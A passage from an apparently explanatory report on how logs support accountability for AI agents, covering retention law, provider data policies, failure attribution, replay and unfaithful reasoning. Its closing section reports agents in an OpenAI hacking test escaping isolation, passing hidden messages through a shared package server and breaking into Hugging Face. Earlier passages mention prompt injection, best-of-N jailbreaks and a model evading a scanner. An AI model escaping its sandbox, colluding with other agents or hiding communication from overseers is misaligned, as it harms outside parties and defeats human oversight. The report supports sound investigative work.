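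The main advantage of a blockchain over an ordinary witness is that the parties don't have to choose a witness beforehand. They still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the retailer, because otherwise the retailer could anchor two versions of its log under different accounts. The retailer and its delivery partner already have a contract, which could name a timestamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such a service may be cheaper and simpler here. For audits within one company, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite.

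Anchoring a log by publishing its hashes doesn't make the log complete or true. A false approval gets an anchor just as valid as a genuine one does, and an upload that bypasses the software leaves no record to anchor. If the retailer loses the log, nobody can recover the events from the published hashes. An operator can also delay anchoring to gain time to change the log, so someone has to watch for late anchors.

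Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future versions could run the gateway on secure hardware that proves which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't switched off the gateway's recording.

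## Retention, privacy and legal duties

If a customer complains that the delivery partner has her home address, an investigator would want every message from the agent's run. But if the agent read 214 customer records, a full-text log also contains the addresses of 213 other customers. It may also contain passwords that a tool returned, or the prices the retailer has agreed with its partner. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of this without touching the customer database, and the longer the retailer keeps its logs, the more data an intruder can steal.

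### How much text there is

Storage costs are a weaker reason to delete logs than they may seem. Take again the company whose agents make 1,000,000 calls a day. Suppose each tool call comes with one model call of the median size in Zhu and colleagues' data, with 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones. At about four bytes per token, a log that keeps every request whole needs

1,000,000 × 119,875 × 4 bytes ≈ 480 gigabytes a day.

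Most of that is re-sent history. A log that stores each piece of text once needs far less space, and Shah and Kathrotia's 524-byte records need even less because they leave out the text.

| What the log keeps | Per day | 30 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request in full | 480 GB | 14 TB | 88 TB |
| Each piece of text once | 3.5 GB | 105 GB | 640 GB |
| Records without text | 0.5 GB | 16 GB | 96 GB |

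At an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing six months of full requests costs about $2,000 a month, or about $15 if each text is stored only once. These estimates are rough because they use medians from programming work. A few very long sessions would raise the total, and screenshots would raise it much more. Still, Srikumar and Nguyen's warning about the cost of full logging seems to apply more to analysing the text than to storing it. For most companies, the main drawback of keeping the text is the risk to the people it mentions and the secrets it contains.

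### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The retailer's support agent, which deals with late orders, almost certainly belongs to neither group, but an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would be high-risk.

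| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that the logs be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of daily use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

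The minimum periods come from Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, and from the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both require the period to suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Both cover only logs under the party's control. If the deployer runs the harness and another company hosts the model, each may hold only part of the evidence, and neither article requires anyone to combine the parts.

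None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches its applicant-screening agent in 2026 could run it for years without these duties, though replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

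The three articles leave out much of what an investigator needs. They don't mention a full transcript, the text of prompts or the name of whoever approved an action, except for the people who verify biometric matches. They also don't require a hash chain, an outside witness or any other safeguard against tampering. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions falls short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. The argument fits the retailer's case, where the approval matters more than the model's output. But Article 12 is worded loosely enough for a company to argue the opposite, and no authority can settle the question through enforcement before December 2027.

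The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power goes further than the six-month rule, but it can't bring back logs that the company has already deleted. With some exceptions, it covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. It could cover an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, but would not cover one that the retailer builds on OpenAI's model.

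### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits how long an organisation may keep logs that contain personal data. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data that its purpose requires. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the organisation has to name a purpose and justify the period it chooses. It would struggle to justify keeping 214 home addresses because they might be useful one day.

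The log retention rules in Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act expressly don't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Act requires records of events, while the GDPR mainly restricts keeping message text. A company with a high-risk system can keep the event records for six months and delete most of the message text sooner. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep logs. The retailer has no such baseline because its agent isn't high-risk. It must justify the whole retention period by its own needs, such as handling complaints that usually arrive within a few months.

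The customer can also ask the retailer for a copy of the data it holds about her, including data in logs, and in some cases ask it to delete that data. The retailer may refuse to delete what it needs for a legal claim. Deleting her address from an entry in a hash chain breaks the chain. If the entries hold only fingerprints of the text, as in Shah and Kathrotia's design, the retailer can delete the text and the chain still passes every check.

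The leftover fingerprint can sometimes reveal the deleted text, because someone who suspects what the text was can compute the fingerprint of each candidate and compare. A ten-digit phone number has only 10¹⁰ possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second finds the right one within ten seconds. A logging system can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before computing the fingerprint, then deleting that value along with the text.

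These rules may change because the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Parliament and Council were still negotiating that proposal when the AI Act amendments passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What model providers keep

The model provider holds a second copy of the conversation, at least for a while. The table compares OpenAI's terms for business customers, from its data guide for developers, with Anthropic's, from *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*.

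| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Deletion within 30 days |
| Longer retention | If the law requires it or to prevent harm | Flagged content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Zero retention | With OpenAI's approval | By agreement |
| Most capable models | OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers after written notice | At least 30 days by default |

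Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse. Its endpoint for hosted agents isn't eligible for zero retention and stores the agents' data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and features such as file uploads may override the agreement. Tool servers run by other companies follow their own policies, so an agreement with the model provider doesn't cover the copies they store. An investigator may also have to ask a company other than the model provider for the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is responsible for processing the data when customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

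Anthropic made its largest exception in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began to keep prompts and replies for 30 days even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they can't change records each access.

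Many businesses objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the text in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Willing's headline overstates the change, because in November Anthropic's terms still gave 30 days as the default minimum for all six models on its list.

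OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy, but the two companies' approaches have since become similar.

### After the text is gone

A provider that retains no API traffic can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's existing zero-retention checks evaluated each interaction separately. This means a user can more easily avoid detection by splitting a harmful task across several sessions.

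Both new systems try to restore the comparison without showing the text to the provider's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated software to examine related interactions in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs such as stolen credentials and sends its flags directly to the customer. This suits a bank whose employee's account has been stolen, but it is less reassuring when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer then receives the warning and holds the evidence.

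The same goes for investigations. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the provider's copies were a good check on the harness's record. But the retailer's customer complained after three months, by which time the provider would normally have deleted its copy even without a zero-retention contract. The Stack notes that if the text is stored in the retailer's cloud account, the retailer's own retention policy applies. The investigator's only evidence is then a record the suspect could have changed or deleted. A provider could reduce this problem by keeping a fingerprint of each request after deleting the text, so that the investigator could check the retailer's copy against it.

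### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Both providers' terms allow longer retention when the law requires it, and a copyright lawsuit led a court to impose such a requirement on OpenAI. The New York Times sued the company in 2023 and argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence of copying. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary API traffic as well as conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI said that the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, since it had nothing of theirs to preserve.

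District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. In October the court ended the general duty to preserve data created after 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Judge Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

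The users whose conversations OpenAI preserved weren't parties to the case, and most had no connection with The New York Times. A court can therefore suspend a default 30-day deletion period. If a company never stored the text, a court can't order it to preserve that text, but the company also won't have it if it later needs to defend itself.

A US company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can remedy the harm if such records are permanently lost. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A retailer whose software deletes logs every 30 days needs a way to exempt the disputed run's logs as soon as the complaint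 arrives.

### Machine records as evidence

US courts admit automatic logs fairly readily. The rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, only a person can make such a statement, so courts generally don't treat a machine's own record as hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates. The legal meaning of "hearsay" is narrower than Dai and colleagues' use of the word.

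The retailer's record of the upload time would count as a machine's record. A manager's note that "the partner needs these addresses" is a person's statement, so it would need a hearsay exception, such as the one for regularly kept business records. The model's own explanations don't fit clearly into either category, and US courts have settled little about how to treat them.

Whoever offers a log as evidence must still show that it is what they claim. Under Rule 901, they can do this with evidence that the process that produced the log gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a qualified person to certify an electronic record in writing, which usually removes the need to call a witness. The certificate can rely on matching digital fingerprints (hashes) to show that a copy is identical to the original. The other side can still argue that the original is incomplete or false,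 and the SWE-agent records with missing replies would be easy to challenge.

In court, a monitor's score that rates a run as probable theft may have to meet a stricter standard than a timestamp, because the score is much closer to an expert's opinion. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

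### What each compromise gives up

Several techniques let a company keep part of the evidence with less risk, but each makes some later question impossible or much harder to answer.

| Technique | Question the retailer may no longer be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Redact names and addresses | Was this customer's home address in the file? |
| Store fingerprints of arguments | What did the file contain, if no copy survives? |
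| Encrypt the log and split the key | Has the agent sent other customers' addresses to strangers? |
| Keep full text for 30 days, then a summary | Did the employee forbid the agent to share home addresses? |

Redaction works best for passwords and access keys, which an investigator rarely needs to read. It works less well for customer data because software usually finds that data by matching patterns, which can miss an address in an unusual format or erase something useful, such as a parcel number that looks like a card number. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code preserves more information, since an investigator can see that two calls concerned the same person. But someone has to keep the list that links codes to names, and the coded data is still personal data under the GDPR.

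An investigator can use fingerprints of arguments to confirm a suspicion, but not to form one. If the partner hands over the file it received, the investigator can check whether it is the file that the agent uploaded. But if the partner has added a single comma, the fingerprints differ completely, and the investigator can't tell the edited file from an unrelated one.

Splitting a key means that no single person can read the log. In a common method, the company hides the key as the starting point of a straight line and gives each of three people one point on it. Suppose the key is 42 and the line is

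*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x*.

The three shares are *f*(1) = 59, *f*(2) = 76 and *f*(3) = 93. The first two holders can work out the slope, 76 − 59 = 17, and then the key, 59 − 17 = 42. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can have any starting value. Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic that rules out even partial hints. The retailer could give the shares to its data protection officer, its auditor and a representative of its employees. Any two of them can open the disputed run within a day, but searching for similar runs requires decrypting the whole log, which the split was meant to prevent. If two of the three lose their shares, nobody can read the log.

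Summaries take up little space and can leave out personal details, but like compaction they can lose an early instruction. The summary "Sent late-order file to partner, approved by manager" omits the rule that the customer's complaint depends on, and after 30 days nobody can check it against the original.

The retailer can combine these measures, which works better than using any one alone. It can keep the short records, with approvals and fingerprints, for a year or more, and redact credentials before anything reaches the log. It can keep the full text, encrypted under a split key, for about as long as complaints usually take to arrive. With a 30-day limit, the text would have been deleted two months before this customer wrote in.

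## What a complete record shows about responsibility

Suppose the retailer had kept the full text of the disputed run, and an independent second record matched it entry for entry. The investigator could then read everything that led up to the moment when the customer's home address reached the delivery partner. The argument that such a log makes the agent accountable has five steps:

1. The record is true and complete.
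2. It shows which action did the harm.
3. It shows why the agent took that action.
4. It shows who answers for the agent.
5. Someone can demand that answer and impose consequences.

Nian and colleagues defend a version of this argument, in which accountability becomes achievable once an auditor can tell from the record alone whether the agent followed each rule and which chain of parties was responsible for each breach. Their definition of accountability requires nothing more, so it doesn't need the fifth step. Ojewale and colleagues also require actors whom others can identify and question, and the possibility of consequences.

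In one version of the run, an employee asks the agent to send the partner last week's late orders but to leave out home addresses. The agent reads the records in batches, and when the harness compacts the conversation, the summary omits the instruction about addresses. The agent then writes a file that includes them. The harness holds the upload for approval, a manager approves it, and the file goes to the partner.

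### Which step did the harm

The log shows exactly which call sent the address, but the upload only carried out what earlier steps had prepared. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a similar example. A support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, and calls the refund tool. The tool call moved the money, but the agent had decided to issue the refund one step earlier.

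Researchers who study failed runs usually look for one decisive step, but they disagree about what makes a step decisive. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest error that contributed to the failure and that nobody repaired, which in the retailer's run is the summary. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If someone was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the paper counts the missed check as the decisive step, which here would be the manager's approval. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines it as the first change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result, which here is the upload.

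So three reasonable definitions lead to three different steps in the same complete log. An engineer who wants to repair the harness would start with the summary, and a retailer that wants to improve its approvals would start with the manager. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a run to have several failure-inducing steps, each with its own explanation and a better alternative.

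### How often anyone finds it

Even with a fixed definition, finding the step that caused a failure is hard. The first widely used test set, Who&When, dates from 2025 and contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Its logs include what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log.

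Later test sets have fuller or longer records. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), also in the table, trained a program to compare the steps of a run by their wording and pick the most likely culprit.

| Test | Failed runs | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 184 | About 14% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 220 | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and reruns | 220 | 33.3% |
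| Zhang and colleagues, long runs | 1,140 | 24.1% |
| Duan and colleagues, planted errors | 6,257 | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, natural failures | 218 | 27.1% |

The one high score comes from runs in *Who&When Pro*, which replays a successful run up to some point and then injects a failure. These runs average only 7.5 steps. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on naturally occurring failures, it found fewer than a third of the decisive steps. An investigator considering buying such a tool should ask whether the seller tested it on injected or natural failures.

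The responsible step seems harder to find in long runs. Zhang and colleagues ran five earlier methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods named the right step in 30–36% of the Who&When cases, but in only 3–13% of the team's own cases, where the average run has 156 steps. The tasks differ too, so length may not explain the whole gap, and a stronger model might do better. Pairs of trained annotators also chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and 38.1% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. They agreed on the responsible role in 66.1% of cases.

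The consequences of an error can look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, then tries and fails to recover over the following steps. A reader who looks for the most obviously bad step will pick one of those recovery attempts. The paper's method therefore passes suspicion from each step back to the earlier steps it relied on. With one of the two models tested, the method found between 23% and 62% of the decisive steps, depending on the test set.

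Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. The usual convention is to mark the point of giving up as the decisive step. That point tends to come last, so a rule that always names the last step, whatever the run contains, scored 67–96% on their data. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance.

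### Testing a cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. The missing limit and the leaked addresses appear in the same log, but the agent might have included the addresses even with the limit. To find out, someone has to restore the run to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. For the paper, two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a run in this way, and the other found three.

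At the retailer, the investigator could restore the run to the moment after the summary, on copies of the systems that can't reach the partner. The agent would continue 100 times with the summary as it was and 100 times with the limit put back. Suppose that it writes addresses into the file 90 times in the first group and 5 times in the second. The effect of the missing limit is

P(addresses | limit missing) − P(addresses | limit present) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

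If these rates are exact, at most 5 of the 90 bad runs would have gone wrong with the limit in place, so the limit would have prevented at least 85 of the failures, or about 94%. That is strong evidence, but it concerns runs of this kind, and the original run could be one of the remaining 6%.

Shah's method doesn't require guessing in advance which step was responsible. It has the agent redo its decision at one step, continues the run from there many times, and measures how often the outcome changes. But redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome.

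Causes that work only together need a different calculation. The address left the company because the agent put it in the file and because the manager approved the file. Undoing either failure would have prevented the whole leak, so a test of one failure at a time makes each fully responsible, and the shares add up to 200%. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages over the orders in which the failures can be added. A failure adds nothing when it comes first and completes the harm when it comes second, so each gets

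½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½.

Shah checked this on an artificial run in which two of three steps had to fail together. The method scored those two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and the third about 0. A score near one half doesn't mean the manager deserves half the blame, because she may have had a duty to open the file, whereas the software that wrote the summary has no duties.

### Why a replay may not repeat the action

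All of these tests require the investigator to return to an earlier point in the run, and a log of every message isn't enough for that because a model's output is normally partly random. Developers can often set the "temperature" to zero, so that the model produces the most likely word each time, but Shah points out that the output of hosted models still varies and that some current models may not accept the setting.

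The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer that keeps four significant digits calculates (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, as in 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4), it gets 1,001. Real models keep more digits, but the order of their additions can depend on which other customers' requests the server is handling at the same time. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that such a difference can change one token, and the rest of the text continues from there.

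Shah found that a local model with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly. The retailer's agent runs on a provider's servers, so the investigator can't set up these conditions. Resending the old text also makes the model rebuild its internal state instead of resuming the original one. According to *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), earlier studies using this shortcut did not measure how much noise it added.

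The agent's environment is just as hard to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of the model. When tools failed 5% of the time, runs restored from the saved states diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. When tools failed 20% of the time, they diverged in 20 of the 24. Five copies restored from the same state still always agreed with one another. The saved state didn't include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so all five copies started from the same wrong position in that sequence. When the position was saved too, the restored runs all matched the original.

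Five replays that all give the same result therefore don't show that the original run went the same way. To show that, an investigator has to compare the steps of the replays with those of the original. Comparing final scores isn't enough, because in this experiment the score was the same every time, even when the steps differed.

Real services also change. Three months later, the customer database has new entries, and the provider may have retired the model. The retailer can't upload the file to the partner again as a test, and Shah's method leaves out tools with real side effects for the same reason. The investigator can estimate how often an agent in that position would have included the addresses, but can't rerun the original upload under the same conditions.

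### Why the agent acted

The third step of the argument concerns motive. Suppose the log contains the model's written reasoning, and just before creating the file the model writes, "The partner needs addresses to plan its routes." The model may have included the addresses for this reason, or something else, such as a note in a customer record, may have caused the choice even though the stated reason is plausible.

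Experiments show that models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a set of example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with other reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. The rates for current models may differ.

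The 25% figure gives an idea of how little silence proves. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that a note in the records influenced the agent and that it didn't. If influenced models stay silent 75% of the time and uninfluenced ones always do, the probability of influence after reading reasoning that doesn't mention the note is

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%.

The clean explanation lowered the suspicion only from 50% to 43%. An admission is much stronger evidence. OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was evading a scanner, and few investigators would need further proof that it had the scanner in mind.

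Often the investigator can't read the reasoning, because harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex encrypt it in their logs. Providers may also return a summary instead of the full text. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor, so even the full text may be weaker evidence than it once was.

A more reliable approach is to change the suspected influence and see whether the behaviour changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The apparent source of a claim can matter as much as its content. An investigator could test the note's influence at the retailer by removing it or relabelling its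 source.

The agent's motive may not matter much in an ordinary malfunction. If restoring the lost limit stops the leak, the retailer knows what to repair. Motive matters more if the agent seems to have worked around a block on purpose. As for the employee's motives, the log contains her instruction but can't show whether she meant the limit seriously or added it to protect herself.

### Who answers for the agent

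Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability long before AI agents existed, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). All four apply to the retailer:

- **Many hands.** The employee, the manager, the retailer's engineers, the model's developer and the storage company all contributed.
- **Bugs.** People treat errors in software as inevitable, so a lost instruction can pass for bad luck.
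- **The computer as scapegoat.** The manager can say that the agent chose what to put in the file.
- **Ownership without liability.** A developer can sell a product while its contract disclaims responsibility for what the product does.

A complete log helps with the first barrier because it shows what each party contributed. It can weaken the third, since it contains the manager's approval. It does little about the second, because whether losing an instruction counts as bad luck or negligence depends on what people knew and what they could have done. It does nothing about the fourth, which depends on contracts and law.

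The table divides the case among four parties and separates what the log contains from what the investigator has to find elsewhere.

| Party | In the log | Outside the log |
|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | Her instruction and the limit she set | Whether anyone had warned her that agents can lose early instructions |
| Deployer (the retailer) | The rule in force and the manager's approval | What it promised its customers, how it trained approvers, and whether this had happened before |
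| Developer of the model and harness | The model version and the text of the summary | What its tests had shown, and what its documentation and contract said |
| Tool provider (the storage service) | The upload and the receipt | Whether it had agreed to restrict or delete personal data |

Instructions may reach people outside the logged traffic. If the manager's superior had told her that morning to approve everything so that deliveries could go out, the log would still contain only her approval.

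A known risk can shift responsibility from one party to another. A retailer that uses Anthropic's harness could have read Anthropic's warning about lost instructions and stored the limit somewhere safer, which moves some of the responsibility from Anthropic to the retailer. A developer's knowledge also changes over time. After internal use of its long-running model exposed failures that its tests had missed, OpenAI could no longer call those failures unforeseen. However, customers' logs don't show when a developer learned of a risk.

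Duties come from laws, contracts and job descriptions, so the log entry for the manager's approval is the same whatever her duties were. If her job was to check the contents of every file, her approval was a serious failure. But if it was only to confirm that the partner was a real customer of the retailer's data, she may have done her job properly.

Nian and colleagues could answer that an auditor always judges conduct against stated rules, and that the retailer should state its rules in full. That works for a rule such as "a second person must approve every transfer". But checking conduct against the retailer's rules doesn't show that the rules were adequate, and the customer may well think they weren't. Tracing the chain from employee to agent to storage service also doesn't show how much responsibility each had to her.

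Ojewale and colleagues give an invented example in which the log of a single case would mislead. An AI assistant drafts notes after patient visits, and clinicians remain responsible for checking them. Some patients with abnormal test results get their follow-up care late. The log of one visit would show that a clinician accepted a draft. To judge whether the fault is hers, the hospital also needs to know how often clinicians in general accept drafts nearly unchanged, and what risk assessment its leaders had seen when they extended the assistant to more staff.

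Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue more broadly in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that reviewers need records of the whole process around an automated decision, including how an organisation commissioned, designed and used the system, as well as what the software did. For the retailer, this means keeping the contract, the test results, the training given to approvers and the minutes of the meeting that approved the agent. Much of this material takes up little storage, and it may decide the case more often than additional message logs would.

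### Who can demand an answer

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or employer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a company that shows its log to nobody is not accountable for anything in it, even if the log is perfect.

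The agent can't be the actor in this sense, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but it has no money to pay a fine and no job to lose. Retraining it or switching it off protects people in future but gives the customer no redress.

The forum also has to know that there is something to ask about. In a 2026 case involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the portal was accessed in June, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government received notice in September. Until the government learned of the access, even excellent logs could not help it question OpenAI. The three dates don't establish whether OpenAI could have found out sooner or had good reason to wait, and a forum would want to ask about both.

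A duty to notify closes part of this gap. Under the GDPR, a company that discovers a personal data breach must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, so the duty does not help if nobody reads the log. In the retailer's case, the customer noticed the problem.

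She also can't easily use the log. Her right to see her own data doesn't cover the full run, which also contains other customers' records. The data protection authority can demand more and impose a fine. A court can order the retailer to hand over evidence and pay damages, if she can afford to sue. The same log may therefore lead to serious consequences in one country and none in another, depending on who has the power to demand it.

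### Narrower disputes and deterrence

Supporters of logging can accept all of this and still reply that a good record leaves less to argue about. This is clearly true in the retailer's case. The storage receipt and the file's contents rule out the possibility that the partner got the address only from somewhere else. The employee can show that she set a limit, and the manager can't deny that someone used her account to approve the file. The duty to check the file and whether the harness was adequate remain in dispute, but that is a much smaller case than the one the customer started with.

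Chen and colleagues' tests provide some evidence of this narrowing. Without the agents' inputs and background information about the system, their best method for reading logs named the right component in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. When the log included them, it named the right component in 66% and the right step in 30%, so most of its answers about the step were still wrong. These figures depend on the log's reader knowing the correct result of the task. Without that knowledge, the rate for the step fell to 26%.

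The second part of the reply is that people behave better when they know a record exists. The best evidence for this comes from outside AI. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and telling the villages in advance, reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. However, the villages faced a near-certain inspection, not just the existence of a record.

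In a simple model, a wrongdoer faces consequences with probability *r* · *i* · *c*, where *r* is the share of runs that someone reviews, *i* is the probability that a review identifies the responsible person, and *c* is the probability that consequences then follow. Suppose the retailer reviews 5% of transfers and acts on half of the cases it solves. Better logs that raise *i* from 30% to 90% increase a dishonest employee's risk of consequences from 0.75% to 2.25%. If the retailer then reviews half of all transfers, the risk rises to 22.5%.

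Deterrence works on the employee, the manager and the companies involved because they have something to lose. There is no comparable reason to expect it to work on the model. A retailer that wants its logs to deter misuse should have someone read a fixed share of the transfers, and should tell its staff that this happens.

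## A test case: the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet, and it did not discover that they were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have since published reports based on partly different records, so it is possible to compare what investigators could learn from each record.

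### From a test to an intrusion

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a highly persistent internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out the outside investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

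Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reported on 26 August that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they shared Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They left messages for one another on it, first in files and later in folder names. They also found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

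| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody |
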